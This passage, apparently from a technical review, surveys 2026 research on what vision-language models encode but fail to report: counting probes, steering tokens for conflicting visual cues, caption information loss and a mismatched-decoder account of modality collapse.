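The method that El-Shangiti and colleagues propose for practical use needs only the error probe. If the probe gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the answer is wrong, the model gets the picture again with its previous answer and the message "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". The researchers compared this with sending the message every time and with sending it equally often but on randomly chosen pictures. Some of the accuracies were, in per cent:

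| Model | Pictures | First answer | Asked again if the probe predicts an error | Always asked again | Asked again at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | Mixed colours and shapes | 26.5 | 31.8 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | Mixed colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Mixed colours and shapes | 71.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | One colour, mixed shapes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 71.9 |
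| Qwen3-VL-8B | CountBench (real-world pictures) | 79.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 81.1 |

The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B. Gains averaged 5.3 points on the drawings and 6.4 on CountBench.

Most of this improvement came from asking the model again rather than from using the probe to decide when to ask. For the three larger models, using the probe was on average only 0.3 points more accurate than always asking again. The probe does save computation, because fewer pictures need a second answer. It mattered more for InternVL2-1B, where always asking again lowered accuracy on two datasets.

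Even there, the gain may depend little on information the model has about the count. When the probe correctly flagged an error by InternVL2-1B, the second answer was right 8% to 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the other eight numbers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the second answer was right in 25% to 61% of such cases, so those answers must have been based partly on the picture.

The wording of the second prompt also had a large effect. On one-colour drawings with mixed shapes, replacing that prompt with a first-person admission of a mistake and a promise to recount step by step raised InternVL2-1B's gain from 6.9 to 16.7 points. Someone who has labelled pictures to train an error probe could instead use them to train a probe for the true count and take its output as the answer. Judging by the probe scores, that would often be more accurate than asking the model again.

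The experiments used models from two families, with at most 8 billion parameters, and counts of at most nine objects. The steering results come from a single model. Shkolnikov's prompting and LoRA experiments used only models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

### Larger models and larger counts

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B. They showed it small Go boards with up to 20 black stones, mixed with white ones, and asked for step-by-step answers. Accuracy fell above about five black stones and was close to random guessing above eight.

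They didn't train a probe to predict the total. Their probe looks at the visual token $z_i$ for each position on the board and decides whether a black stone is there. The researchers then add up its decisions:

$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i).$$

This sum differed from the true count by less than 0.1 on average. The model had therefore encoded where the stones were, though the experimenters computed the sum themselves. The result rules out poor vision as the main cause of the wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the activations contained the total.

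Pang and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to count up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. When shown 50 stones or more, it never gave the right number, and its answers clustered around values such as 49, 5 and 6. But after separate training on comparisons, also with at most 49 stones, it could often tell whether a picture of 75 stones matched a list of 75 characters, so it must have had some measure of quantity that it couldn't turn into a number. Within the range it had learned, hiding up to five of the stones that the probe had found lowered its answer by exactly that many, so the model was using the features that the probe detected to count.

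Counting repeated actions in a video requires a total that no single frame contains. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 repetitions and trained a linear probe on the same vector that produces the start of the model's answer. Always answering "10" would give a mean error of 5 on their balanced set of clips. Qwen3-VL-8B's own answers were off by 7.88 on average, and the probe's by 3.05. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B, another open VLM, the errors were 3.91 and 2.49, and nearly all of the difference came from clips with 14 or more repetitions.

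Longer clips usually contain more repetitions, so the probe might have been estimating length. Khoshnoodi and Bargal checked this for Cosmos-Reason2. After they removed the effect of duration, the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's text answers.

Another test used animated clips in which, for example, a disc flashes 1 to 20 times in four seconds. The probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 0.59, while the model's text answers were off by 7.77. This result is the hardest in the paper to interpret, though it looks like the strongest. The models received 16 frames of each clip, which can show at most eight separate flashes, so no viewer could count 14 or more from those frames. Yet for counts of 14 to 20, the probe was within one of the right number 93.5% of the time. It had probably learned the pattern that each flash rate produces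 in the sampled frames. The exercise clips for Cosmos-Reason2, with a median of 57 frames, are a fairer test and show a much smaller gap between the probe and the text answers.

### Count directions and the output layer

The output layer may not use a count that is present in the last layer's activation $h$. Its score for "3" is $w_3^\top h$, where $w_3$ is the row of weights for that token. If the count is encoded along a direction $c$, moving $h$ by an amount $a$ along $c$ changes the score by $a\,w_3^\top c$. This change is zero when $w_3$ and $c$ are at right angles, even if a probe can read the count clearly.

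In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) measured these angles in text-only models, which had to count things such as the cats mentioned in a passage. Linear probes predicted the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. In Qwen3-8B, the average absolute cosine between the probes' directions and the output layer's rows for number tokens was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions, and it did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. A probe for the token the model was about to write gave 0.115, so a readout direction can align with the output layer when the model uses it. El-Shangiti and colleagues' comparison lacks such baselines.

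Garcia then tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Change to the model | Choosing only among the digits 1 to 9 | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Retrained output rows for the nine digits | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 96.0 | 83.1 |

Retraining the nine rows helped only when the model had to choose a digit. When it could write anything, other tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, still scored higher. LoRA on the attention layers also worked when the output was unrestricted, and afterwards the correct digit usually ranked much higher in the logit lens.

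But the angles can't be the whole explanation. When Garcia used more natural passages, such as a description of a park, Qwen3-8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time, even though the cosine was just as low as before, at 0.015. Later layers can move the count from one direction to another before the output, so a direction measured earlier may be at right angles to the digits without causing errors. In another run, LoRA on only the feed-forward networks gave 96% accuracy in free writing, although the logit lens still ranked the correct digit in the thousands. A model can therefore learn to give the right count without the alignment that Garcia's account predicts.

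### Whether "three" has one direction

El-Shangiti and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of picture. A probe trained on drawn circles would work on other pictures only if the model encoded number similarly in both. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this in 46 vision encoders, using images of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres.

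For each kind of image, they paired pictures of two objects with similar pictures of three. They subtracted the "two" vector from the "three" vector in each pair and averaged the differences to get a direction from "two" to "three". In every test, this direction agreed with the differences in other pairs of the same kind of image more than chance would predict. With pairs of a different kind, it did so in only 46.9% of tests.

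The result depended on how the encoder was trained. In an encoder trained on class labels, the direction carried over in 4 of the 12 combinations of image types. In a CLIP model it carried over in all 12, but weakly. The average cosine was 0.08 to 0.29 between image types, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one type. Some of these failures are unsurprising, since recognising a handwritten "3" is reading rather than counting. Dots and spheres are a fairer comparison, and SigLIP came much closer to a shared direction for them, with cosines of about 0.5.

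## Conflicting visual cues that prompts cannot select

In the matching and counting experiments, readouts often recovered information missing from the text answers. A prompt can also fail because the model represents the requested feature only weakly. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested this with pictures in which each visual cue shows a different object. For example, a boat might fill the left half and a cat the right half. The object the model names shows which cue it followed, and researchers can then prompt it to follow another.

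### Seven kinds of conflict

The researchers built seven sets of test pictures from photographs of 16 kinds of object:

- **Left or right:** two photographs stand side by side.
- **Top or bottom:** one photograph stands above the other.
- **Foreground or background:** one photograph partly covers another.
- **Red, green or blue:** the brightness patterns of three photographs fill the three colour channels.
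- **Low or high frequency:** one photograph supplies the broad, blurry shapes and another the fine detail.
- **Amplitude or phase:** a Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. One photograph supplies the strengths of the waves (amplitude) and another their positions (phase).
- **Object or text:** the name of one object runs across a photograph of another.

Every object appears equally often in every cue, so a model that tends to answer "cat" doesn't seem to prefer the left. The neutral question is "Which option best describes the image?", followed by all 16 names. If $n_c$ is the number of answers that name the object shown by cue $c$, the bias towards that cue is

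$$\text{Bias}_c = \frac{n_c}{n_1 + \dots + n_N},$$

where $N$ is the number of cues in the picture. Suppose a model names the left object 60 times, the right object 30 times and an absent object 10 times. Its bias towards the left is 60/90, or 67%. Because the formula ignores answers that name absent objects, it can hide a prompt that merely confuses the model.

Gavrikov and colleagues also collected ten human answers per picture through mobile apps. The table shows the bias, in per cent, towards the cue in the first column for people and four open VLMs (two sizes of Gemma 4, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), first with the neutral question and then with a prompt that asks for that cue.

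| Cue | People | Models, neutral question | Models, targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 51.2 | 47.2–72.2 | 99.8–100 |
| Top | 50.5 | 34.8–69.1 | 99.9–100 |
| Text | 32.5 | 6.6–43.3 | 98.5–99.6 |
| Foreground | 59.5 | 51.9–55.3 | 54.6–75.7 |
| Background | 40.5 | 44.7–48.1 | 53.5–68.1 |
| Low frequency | 79.5 | 42.1–60.4 | 56.5–67.5 |
| High frequency | 20.5 | 39.6–57.9 | 47.9–66.7 |
| Red | 20.0 | 29.1–32.6 | 27.9–33.0 |
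| Green | 71.2 | 47.1–60.9 | 48.8–64.0 |
| Blue | 8.8 | 10.0–20.3 | 12.9–29.0 |
| Amplitude | 2.6 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2–3.5 |

People and models both preferred phase to amplitude, the foreground to the background, green to red, and red to blue. They differed most clearly on frequency, where people strongly favoured low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes. Part of this difference probably comes from how finely people and models sampled the picture. Phone screens make fine detail hard to see, and limiting the smaller Gemma model to 70 visual tokens per picture instead of 1,120 raised its bias towards low frequencies from 42.1% to 80.5%.

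### What a prompt can select

To test prompting fairly, the researchers had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, propose up to 12 wordings for each cue and VLM. They chose among these using pictures of 16 other kinds of object. For the left cue, asking about "the left half of the image" was enough.

Prompts selected a side, the object or the text almost perfectly, but were much less effective at selecting the foreground, the background or the frequencies. They hardly changed the choice of colour channel, except for a modest gain on blue in some models. The formula understates the failure on amplitude. Averaged over all models tested, the targeted prompts raised the share of answers naming the amplitude object from 0.3% to 2.2%, while answers naming neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%.

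Larger models followed the prompts better on some of these cues. The bias towards the foreground under a targeted prompt was 53.1% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 74.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Worked examples rarely helped. The researchers put five pictures before the question, each answered according to the target cue. The smaller Gemma model chose the bottom object 95.4% of the time, whether the examples favoured the bottom or the top.

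When asked to explain the examples, the models never described the amplitude object. They usually described both the foreground and the background object but almost never identified depth as the deciding factor. They stated the text rule in 74% to 100% of explanations, but their bias towards the text with these examples was at most 39.1%. The examples therefore failed to make the models follow the text, although a direct instruction almost always did.

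### Probing for each cue

Gavrikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens at every layer to name the object in each cue. For a picture with a boat in front of a cat, the probe has to output "boat" for the foreground and "cat" for the background. Just after the model had cut the picture into patches, the probes were right 13% to 32% of the time. Accuracy then rose and peaked late in the vision encoder or early in the language model:

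| Conflict | Highest probe accuracy in any layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Left or right, top or bottom, object or text | 96–99 |
| Foreground or background | at most 86 |
| Low or high frequency | at most 72 |
| Amplitude or phase | at most 62 |
| Red, green or blue | at most 49 |

The cues that are hard to select with a prompt are also harder for the probes to read. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language model has no linear access to these cues, which limits what any prompt can do.

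This can't explain the whole failure. A probe that recognised both objects but guessed which was in front would score 50%, so a score of 86% means the activations of at least one model contained a good deal of information about depth order. Yet none of the four models followed the prompts more than 72% of the time, averaged over foreground and background. The best probe also beat guessing on amplitude. Its 62% is an average over phase and amplitude, so even if it was always right about phase, it must have named the amplitude object at least 24% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

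The probes may also have missed information. They read all the visual tokens without averaging, which preserves the layout, but each had around a million inputs or more and only 1,200 training pictures for a two-cue conflict. In the depth pictures, the foreground object could be in different corners. A nonlinear readout could identify the corner in front and then read the object there, but a linear probe can't combine those steps. However, the researchers chose the best training run by its test score, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are.

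### Steering tokens in the frozen encoder

To get past the limits of prompts, Gavrikov and colleagues trained 32 extra vectors, called steering tokens, for each target cue. These join the image patches at the start of the encoder and take part in attention at every layer, so they can change how the frozen encoder processes the image. The projector then merges them into eight tokens, which the language model receives around the ordinary visual tokens. In the language model, they also act as a learned prompt, as in prompt tuning.

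Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t - \lambda \log \sum_{c \in S} p_c,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target object's letter and $S$ contains the letters of all the objects in the picture. The first term rewards the target object. The second penalises answers that name an absent object, and $\lambda$, usually 5, sets its weight. The test pictures showed kinds of object that the training pictures did not. The results for the cues that resist prompting were, in per cent:

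| Target cue | InternVL3.5-8B, prompt | InternVL3.5-8B, tokens | Qwen3.5-9B, prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 54.6 | 98.3 | 68.4 | 99.3 |
| Background | 58.7 | 96.9 | 63.2 | 97.3 |
| Low frequency | 67.5 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| High frequency | 47.9 | 98.7 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Red | 28.4 | 29.4 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| Green | 56.5 | 67.1 | 48.8 | 86.2 |
| Blue | 14.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
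| Amplitude | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The tokens reached 87% to 99% on depth and frequency, while prompts reached at most 68% on the same two models. The tokens also kept working under nine other wordings of the neutral question. However, they had a large advantage in training: they received up to 10,000 updates, each on 32 new pictures, while only a dozen candidate prompts were tried.

### Missing or suppressed

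The encoder receives the same steering tokens with every picture, so the tokens can't contain the answer for any particular one. Information about which object is in front must come from the picture, and the model's frozen weights must be able to extract it. But the tokens change the encoder's computation, so the depth order may be weak in the encoder's usual output and become clear only when the tokens are added.

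The tokens also act inside the language model, where they could instead make it use information that was already available. Training them only at the language model's input would help separate the two explanations. If they still worked, the ordinary visual tokens must already have contained the cue.

The colour channels are harder to steer, but their information isn't entirely missing. With $\lambda = 5$, InternVL3.5's tokens reached a bias of 93.0% towards red and towards blue, but 12% to 28% of the answers for the colour cues named an absent object. Even so, at least two thirds of all answers named the object in the requested red or blue channel. The figures in the table come from training with a much larger $\lambda$, which mostly prevented these wrong answers but also removed most of the steering. Amplitude was the only cue that no method could steer the models towards.

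Pictures that contradict what a model learned in training give clearer evidence of suppression. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten VLMs pictures such as a blue banana. Linear probes on early layers read the colour about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". Correct answers correlated much more strongly with how far "blue" scored above "yellow" in the last layer. But that gap is almost the answer itself, so the correlation does little to explain why models succeed or fail.

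A better test is to replace the activations of the whole input with those from a picture of a yellow banana. This switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the pictured colour to the usual one, so the models were using the visual information. Steering the models towards that information improved their answers by at most 3.8%, so knowing that a cue is encoded doesn't make it easy to strengthen.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure on the road

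In their driving study, Theodoridis and colleagues similarly distinguished perceptual failures, where both the model's answer and a linear probe on the last layer do badly, from cognitive failures, where only the answer does badly. The table gives examples from their closest pictures, at 5 metres (10 metres for the question about the side of the road). Accuracies are in per cent, and guessing gives 50 on every question except the count, where it gives 20.

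| Model | Question | Answer | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| Ovis2.5 | Which way is the bicycle moving? | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | Which blinker is on? | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | How many traffic barrels are ahead? | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| DriveFusionQA | On which side of the road is the pedestrian? | 63.0 | 99.0 |

The failure in the first row is mostly perceptual, and those in the other rows are cognitive. Fine-tuning DriveFusionQA for driving did not prevent its failures.

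Models often encode a property well at close range but poorly at a distance. Encoder probes for the presence of a pedestrian or a barrel were close to perfect up to 20 metres but less accurate from 30 to 50. At 30 metres, a barrel covers 34 by 43 pixels of a 1920-by-1080 picture. The language model, which also receives the question, can recover some of the lost accuracy. For pedestrians at 50 metres, the corrected probe accuracy in Ovis2.5 rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. For blinkers, which are much smaller, the encoder retained too little information for this from 20 metres onwards.

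The word "perceptual" can be misleading because the definition depends only on the last layer. At close range, probes that kept the left and right parts of the picture separate could read the pedestrian's direction to some extent from Ovis2.5's vision encoder. Most of that information did not reach the last token, and Theodoridis and colleagues attribute this loss to the language model.

A cognitive failure can depend on the prompt. Qwen3-VL answered every blinker question correctly when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", accuracy fell to 52%. Some failures may also arise because tokens with similar meanings, such as different forms of "none", split the probability that should go to the expected answer. A simple classifier that combined such tokens closed much of the gap in several cases, but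 not for InternVL3.5's blinkers.

### Workers near excavators

A cognitive failure can also occur when the model uses the right evidence but gives it too little weight. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, pasted the same worker near an excavator and far from it in 355 construction scenes. When asked whether the worker was close enough for the machine to hit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly reported a hazard in 74% of the far pictures and InternVL3.5-8B in 100%.

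Zhou describes the model's score for "hazard" over "safe" as

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The model answers "hazard" when $S$ is above zero. For Qwen, $b$ was 0.68 and $\Delta$ was 0.62. Moving the worker closer therefore raised the score as it should, but the average far picture was already above zero. For InternVL, $b$ was 8.03 and $\Delta$ only 1.03.

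Much of this offset came from a worker and an excavator appearing together. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen reported a hazard in only 11% of the scenes. Adding a worker far from the machine raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker close to it. InternVL still reported a hazard in every scene without a worker, so the excavator and the question were enough to produce that answer.

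Linear probes separated near from far pictures better than the models' own scores did. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes reached 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the scores. Removing attention heads or single neurons didn't selectively stop the false alarms, and neither did steering against a "false alarm" direction.

One kind of steering, which Zhou applied only when the probe classified the worker as far away, partly worked for Qwen. It raised the share of far pictures that Qwen classified as safe to 57.5%, compared with 35.5% for a stricter threshold that caught the same share of real hazards. But much of this gain comes from the probe, and using the probe's output as the answer, without steering, was even more accurate.

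Zhou concludes that the models encode the spatial relation but fail to use it in their answers. This holds for the edited pictures, but the evidence from ordinary photographs is much weaker. On 140 unedited pictures, all showing both a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of 70 real hazards but cleared only 8 of 70 safe scenes. The probe for distance scored 0.52, close to chance. It may have learned something specific to the pasted workers, such as how close they stood to the edge of the picture. So it is unclear whether, for real construction sites, Qwen encodes the relation but gives it too little weight, or fails to encode it in a form that a linear probe can read.

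## Why a decoder trained on text uses only part of what an image encoder supplies

In most cases so far, a readout recovered something that the model's answer lacked. One possible reason is that an answer holds very little information. A choice among four letters carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and a yes-or-no answer at most 1 bit. LLaVA's encoder turns each image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 590,000 numbers. An experimenter can train separate probes on them to predict colour, depth, and many other properties.

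### How much one answer reveals

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of this survives in a one-word answer. They showed VLMs pictures of three to ten simple shapes and asked whether a particular object, such as a grey rubber cube, was present. Linear probes then predicted properties of the picture, either from the activations or from the scores that the output layer gave to possible first tokens. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

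| What the probe reads | Colour of the object in question (% correct) | Number of other objects (mean error) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12 | 2.00 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 14 | 1.78 |
| Scores for all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36 | 1.67 |
| About 70 of the highest scores | 85 | 1.27 |
| Activation at the best layer | 85 | 0.60 |

The colour results are somewhat inflated because the question sometimes named the colour. The number of other objects is a cleaner test, since the question never mentioned them. The activations contained a good deal of information about this number, while the scores for "yes" and "no" contained almost none.

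But the 2-bit limit can't explain why a readout beats a prompted answer on the same four-option question. The readout also picks one of four letters, so the same limit applies to it. On point matching, the cosine readout from DINOv2 was right 82% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong letters, each choice carried

$$2 - H(0.82) - 0.18\log_2 3 \approx 1.0 \text{ bit},$$

where $H(0.82) \approx 0.68$ bits is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right. The VLM's letter had room for twice that.

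Users can also ask more questions, with each answer adding at most 2 bits. *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers* (2023) describes a system in which ChatGPT questions a VLM about a picture and then summarises the answers. Human judges picked its descriptions as the most informative three to four times as often as the VLM's own captions. LoRA fine-tuning made written hand angles nearly as accurate as a probe's, even though the answers kept the same format and so could carry no more information than before.

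### What image descriptions leave out

A long description can carry much more information than a single letter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token could carry up to 15 bits, though real text carries far less because its words are partly predictable. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite estimates of about 39 bits per second for human speech and about 10 million bits per second for the signals from the eye to the brain. They compare a word to an index into a table that speaker and listener share. A listener understands "car" by already knowing what cars look like, but the word leaves out whatever distinguishes the particular car being described.

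Information theory sets a limit on any description. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about $X$. If a model computes activations $Z$ from an image $X$, and then a description $D$ from $Z$ alone, the data processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(X;D) \le I(X;Z).$$

Someone who sees only the description can therefore only guess at the details it omits. *MIRL* (2026) applies the inequality "by analogy" to VLMs that describe an image before answering. The inequality doesn't strictly apply to these models because they can still attend to the visual tokens while writing the answer.

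The inequality doesn't determine how much a description loses. Subtracting the bits in a description from the bits in the features may not work either, because $I(X;Z)$ can be infinite for an encoder without randomness, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*. Experiments therefore compare how well people or models answer questions with and without the image. In *VQA* (2015), people who read a caption written by another person answered much less accurately than people who saw the picture.

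Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, ran a larger test on models, with 657 images and about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. Each VLM answered the questions from the images. It also wrote a caption for each image, without knowing the questions, and a text-only model answered from the caption. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost with captions:

| Model | Shopping pages | Documents | Everyday photographs | Scenes for robots |
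|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 4.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

Lengthening captions from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points on average, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35. Giving the models a list of the kinds of information to cover produced worse captions than asking for a long caption, because the models tended to fill in the list like a form.

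All three models could use the full English language, yet LLaVA-OneVision lost far more than GPT-5, so much of the loss must come from what a model notices and writes down rather than from the limits of language. GPT-5 also answered about 98% of the questions correctly when it saw the image, so it could report most of the missing details when asked. That figure is somewhat inflated because questions were added to the test without human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both answered them correctly. Mistakes by the model that read the captions may also account for some of the loss.

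Captions can omit small details that are needed to answer a question. *Read Before You Use* (2026) reports a test on 245 stored memories whose images had been enough to answer a question. When the images were replaced with captions, only 60.8% of the memories were still fully sufficient using GPT-4o-mini's captions, and 67.3% using Qwen3-VL-4B's. One caption described a whiteboard calendar without mentioning which dates were crossed out.

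Turning a description back into a picture is a less reliable test. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) had a model describe 150 generated images, then generated new images from the descriptions. They found substantial perceptual changes between the original and new images in 99.3% of pairs. But an image generator also produces different pictures from the same prompt, and the study did not include pairs generated that way for comparison.

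### The language model as a mismatched decoder

A single letter is enough to give the right answer, so something else must stop the model when it gives a wrong one. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) proposes an explanation from communication theory, where a mismatched decoder is built for one kind of signal but receives another. A language model learns mostly from text how to turn activations into words. In a VLM, it must also do this with visual tokens, whose activations vary in different ways from those of text tokens.

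Let $q(y \mid z, c)$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token $y$, given activations $z$ and a text prompt $c$. Once training ends, this scoring rule is fixed. Mutual information measures what the best possible decoder could learn from $Z$. What a decoder with a fixed rule can extract is the generalized mutual information (GMI), which has the standard definition

$$\text{GMI}(q) = \sup_{s \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(Y \mid Z, C)^s}{\mathbb{E}_{Z'}\left[q(Y \mid Z', C)^s\right]}\right].$$

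Here $Z'$ comes from a picture chosen at random, regardless of its correct answer. The GMI is high when the right answer scores much better with the actual picture than with a random one. The exponent $s$ corrects for a decoder that is consistently too confident or too cautious. If $q$ gives the true probabilities, the GMI equals the mutual information.

Suppose a traffic light is red or green equally often and the colour can be read perfectly from the activations, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A decoder that always gives the right colour a probability of 1 has a GMI of 1 bit. A decoder that gives both colours 0.5 for every picture has a GMI of 0. A decoder that always gives the right colour 0.1 also has a GMI of 0, because it always favours the wrong colour. In all three cases, a probe could still read the colour perfectly.

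Billa calls the difference the accessibility gap. For a property $S$, such as the colour of the light, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{access}} = I(Z;S) - \text{GMI}(S \mid q).$$

However, Billa's paper misstates the definition of GMI by leaving out $s$ and drawing $Z'$ only from inputs with the same correct answer as $Z$. This version is never above zero, even for a perfect decoder, because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The standard definition avoids the problem. The experiments don't depend on either version, because they test the idea with probes, prediction losses and answers.

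### Distance from text and sensitivity

The first of Billa's three theorems, a known result from communication theory, is that the highest rate at which a fixed decoder can extract information is its GMI. This result carries over only loosely to VLMs, because it applies to messages that a sender encodes with random codes, whereas a VLM answers a single question about a picture that nobody encoded for it.

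The second theorem limits how far the GMI for images (or sound) can differ from the GMI for text:

$$\left|\text{GMI}_{\text{image}} - \text{GMI}_{\text{text}}\right| \le \left(1 + e^{LD}\right) L\, W_1.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the text activations must move to match the distribution of the image activations. $L$ is the decoder's sensitivity, the most its log score can change per unit change in the activations. $D$ is the largest distance between any two activations. The loss must be small if image and text activations have similar distributions, or if the decoder is barely sensitive to the difference.

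The third theorem sets a similar limit for a linear probe, $L_h W_1$, where $L_h$ is the probe's sensitivity, without the exponential factor. The theorem applies to a probe whose input shifts from text to images, but Billa's probes were trained directly on the image or speech activations, which is a simpler explanation for their success.

A large upper bound doesn't show that any loss occurs, and these bounds are extremely large. The paper's own figures contradict Billa's claim that the bound is informative for vision. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $L$ is 0.29, $D$ is 28.5 and $W_1$ is 46.3, which gives a bound of about 52,000 nats. One token from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 10.4 nats. Billa also estimates a smaller effective $D$, but even with the lowest values in the paper, the bound is about 280 nats.

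The speech results in Billa's paper contradict its argument that the product $L\,W_1$ can still rank models by how much information they lose. Billa says that Ultravox, which has the highest product (162), lost the most information about who was speaking (39%). But in the paper's tables, the model that lost 39% is Qwen2-Audio, whose product is 19. Ultravox lost 8% on the same recordings.

### Tests on images and speech

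Billa trained linear probes at four points in two speech models and three vision-language models (VLMs). In the VLMs, the language model preserved almost all the information about objects. The clearest example is Prismatic-D, which uses DINOv2 as its encoder. Probes on the projector's output and on the model's last layer both picked the right one of 69 object categories 79.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% for chance.

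In the speech model Qwen2-Audio, the accuracy of a probe for the words spoken rose from 24.2% at the projector to 47.1% at the language model's last layer, while the accuracy of a probe for the speaker fell from 96.1% to 58.9%. This fits the idea that a model trained on text strengthens what text can express. The speaker probe was still far more accurate than guessing among 40 people, so much of the information about the speaker remained.

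To isolate the role of the encoder, Billa compared Prismatic-D with Prismatic-S, which has the same design, language model and training but uses SigLIP, which learned from captions. The probes had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Property | DINOv2, projector | DINOv2, last layer | SigLIP, projector | SigLIP, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 79.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Number of objects | 59.4 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
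| Size of objects | 67.9 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 69.9 |
| Spread across the picture | 46.5 | 48.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

The language model made the number of objects easier to read with SigLIP than with DINOv2, as Billa's account predicts. But most differences are within a point or two, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and nothing was lost with DINOv2. Billa concludes that the scoring rule is the cause, but the comparison can't show this, because only the encoder differed between the two models. Billa also didn't ask these VLMs about the properties in the table, so we can't measure the gap between what probes read and what the models answer.

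Another test removed parts of the projector's output. Billa found the directions along which this output varied most and compared the variation with that of text along the same direction:

$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^\top \Sigma_T u_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the image or speech activations along direction $u_k$, and the numerator is the variance of text activations along the same direction. Billa counted directions with $\rho_k$ below 0.5 as non-text, deleted them and measured how well the model then predicted text. A negative change in the loss means better predictions.

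| Model | Non-text directions | Share of variance | Loss after removing them | Loss after removing text-like directions | Loss after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 11 | 63.6% | −1.4% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 97.6% | −0.1% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Prismatic-D | 53 | 71.0% | −11.1% | −0.07% | −5.1% |
| Prismatic-S | 14 | 24.6% | −0.5% | −0.7% | −0.2% |

The paper's abstract highlights that removing up to 98% of the non-text variation improves the loss. The 98% figure is from Qwen2-Audio, where the loss improved by 0.1%. The improvement for Prismatic-D was much larger. Removing random directions also helped Prismatic-D, but this doesn't count against Billa's claim, because the random directions were drawn from a set of 100 that included the 53 non-text ones. About half of the random directions were therefore non-text, and the gain was about half as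 large as from removing only non-text directions.

The removal test is therefore fair evidence that non-text directions in DINOv2's features disturb the language model's text predictions. It is weaker evidence on whether the model can use those directions to count or judge positions, since a direction that makes text harder to predict may still help answer a question. The non-text share of variance also doesn't track very well whether an encoder was trained on captions. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which was trained on captions, yet 71.9% of the variance in its projector's output was non-text, about the same as for Prismatic-D.

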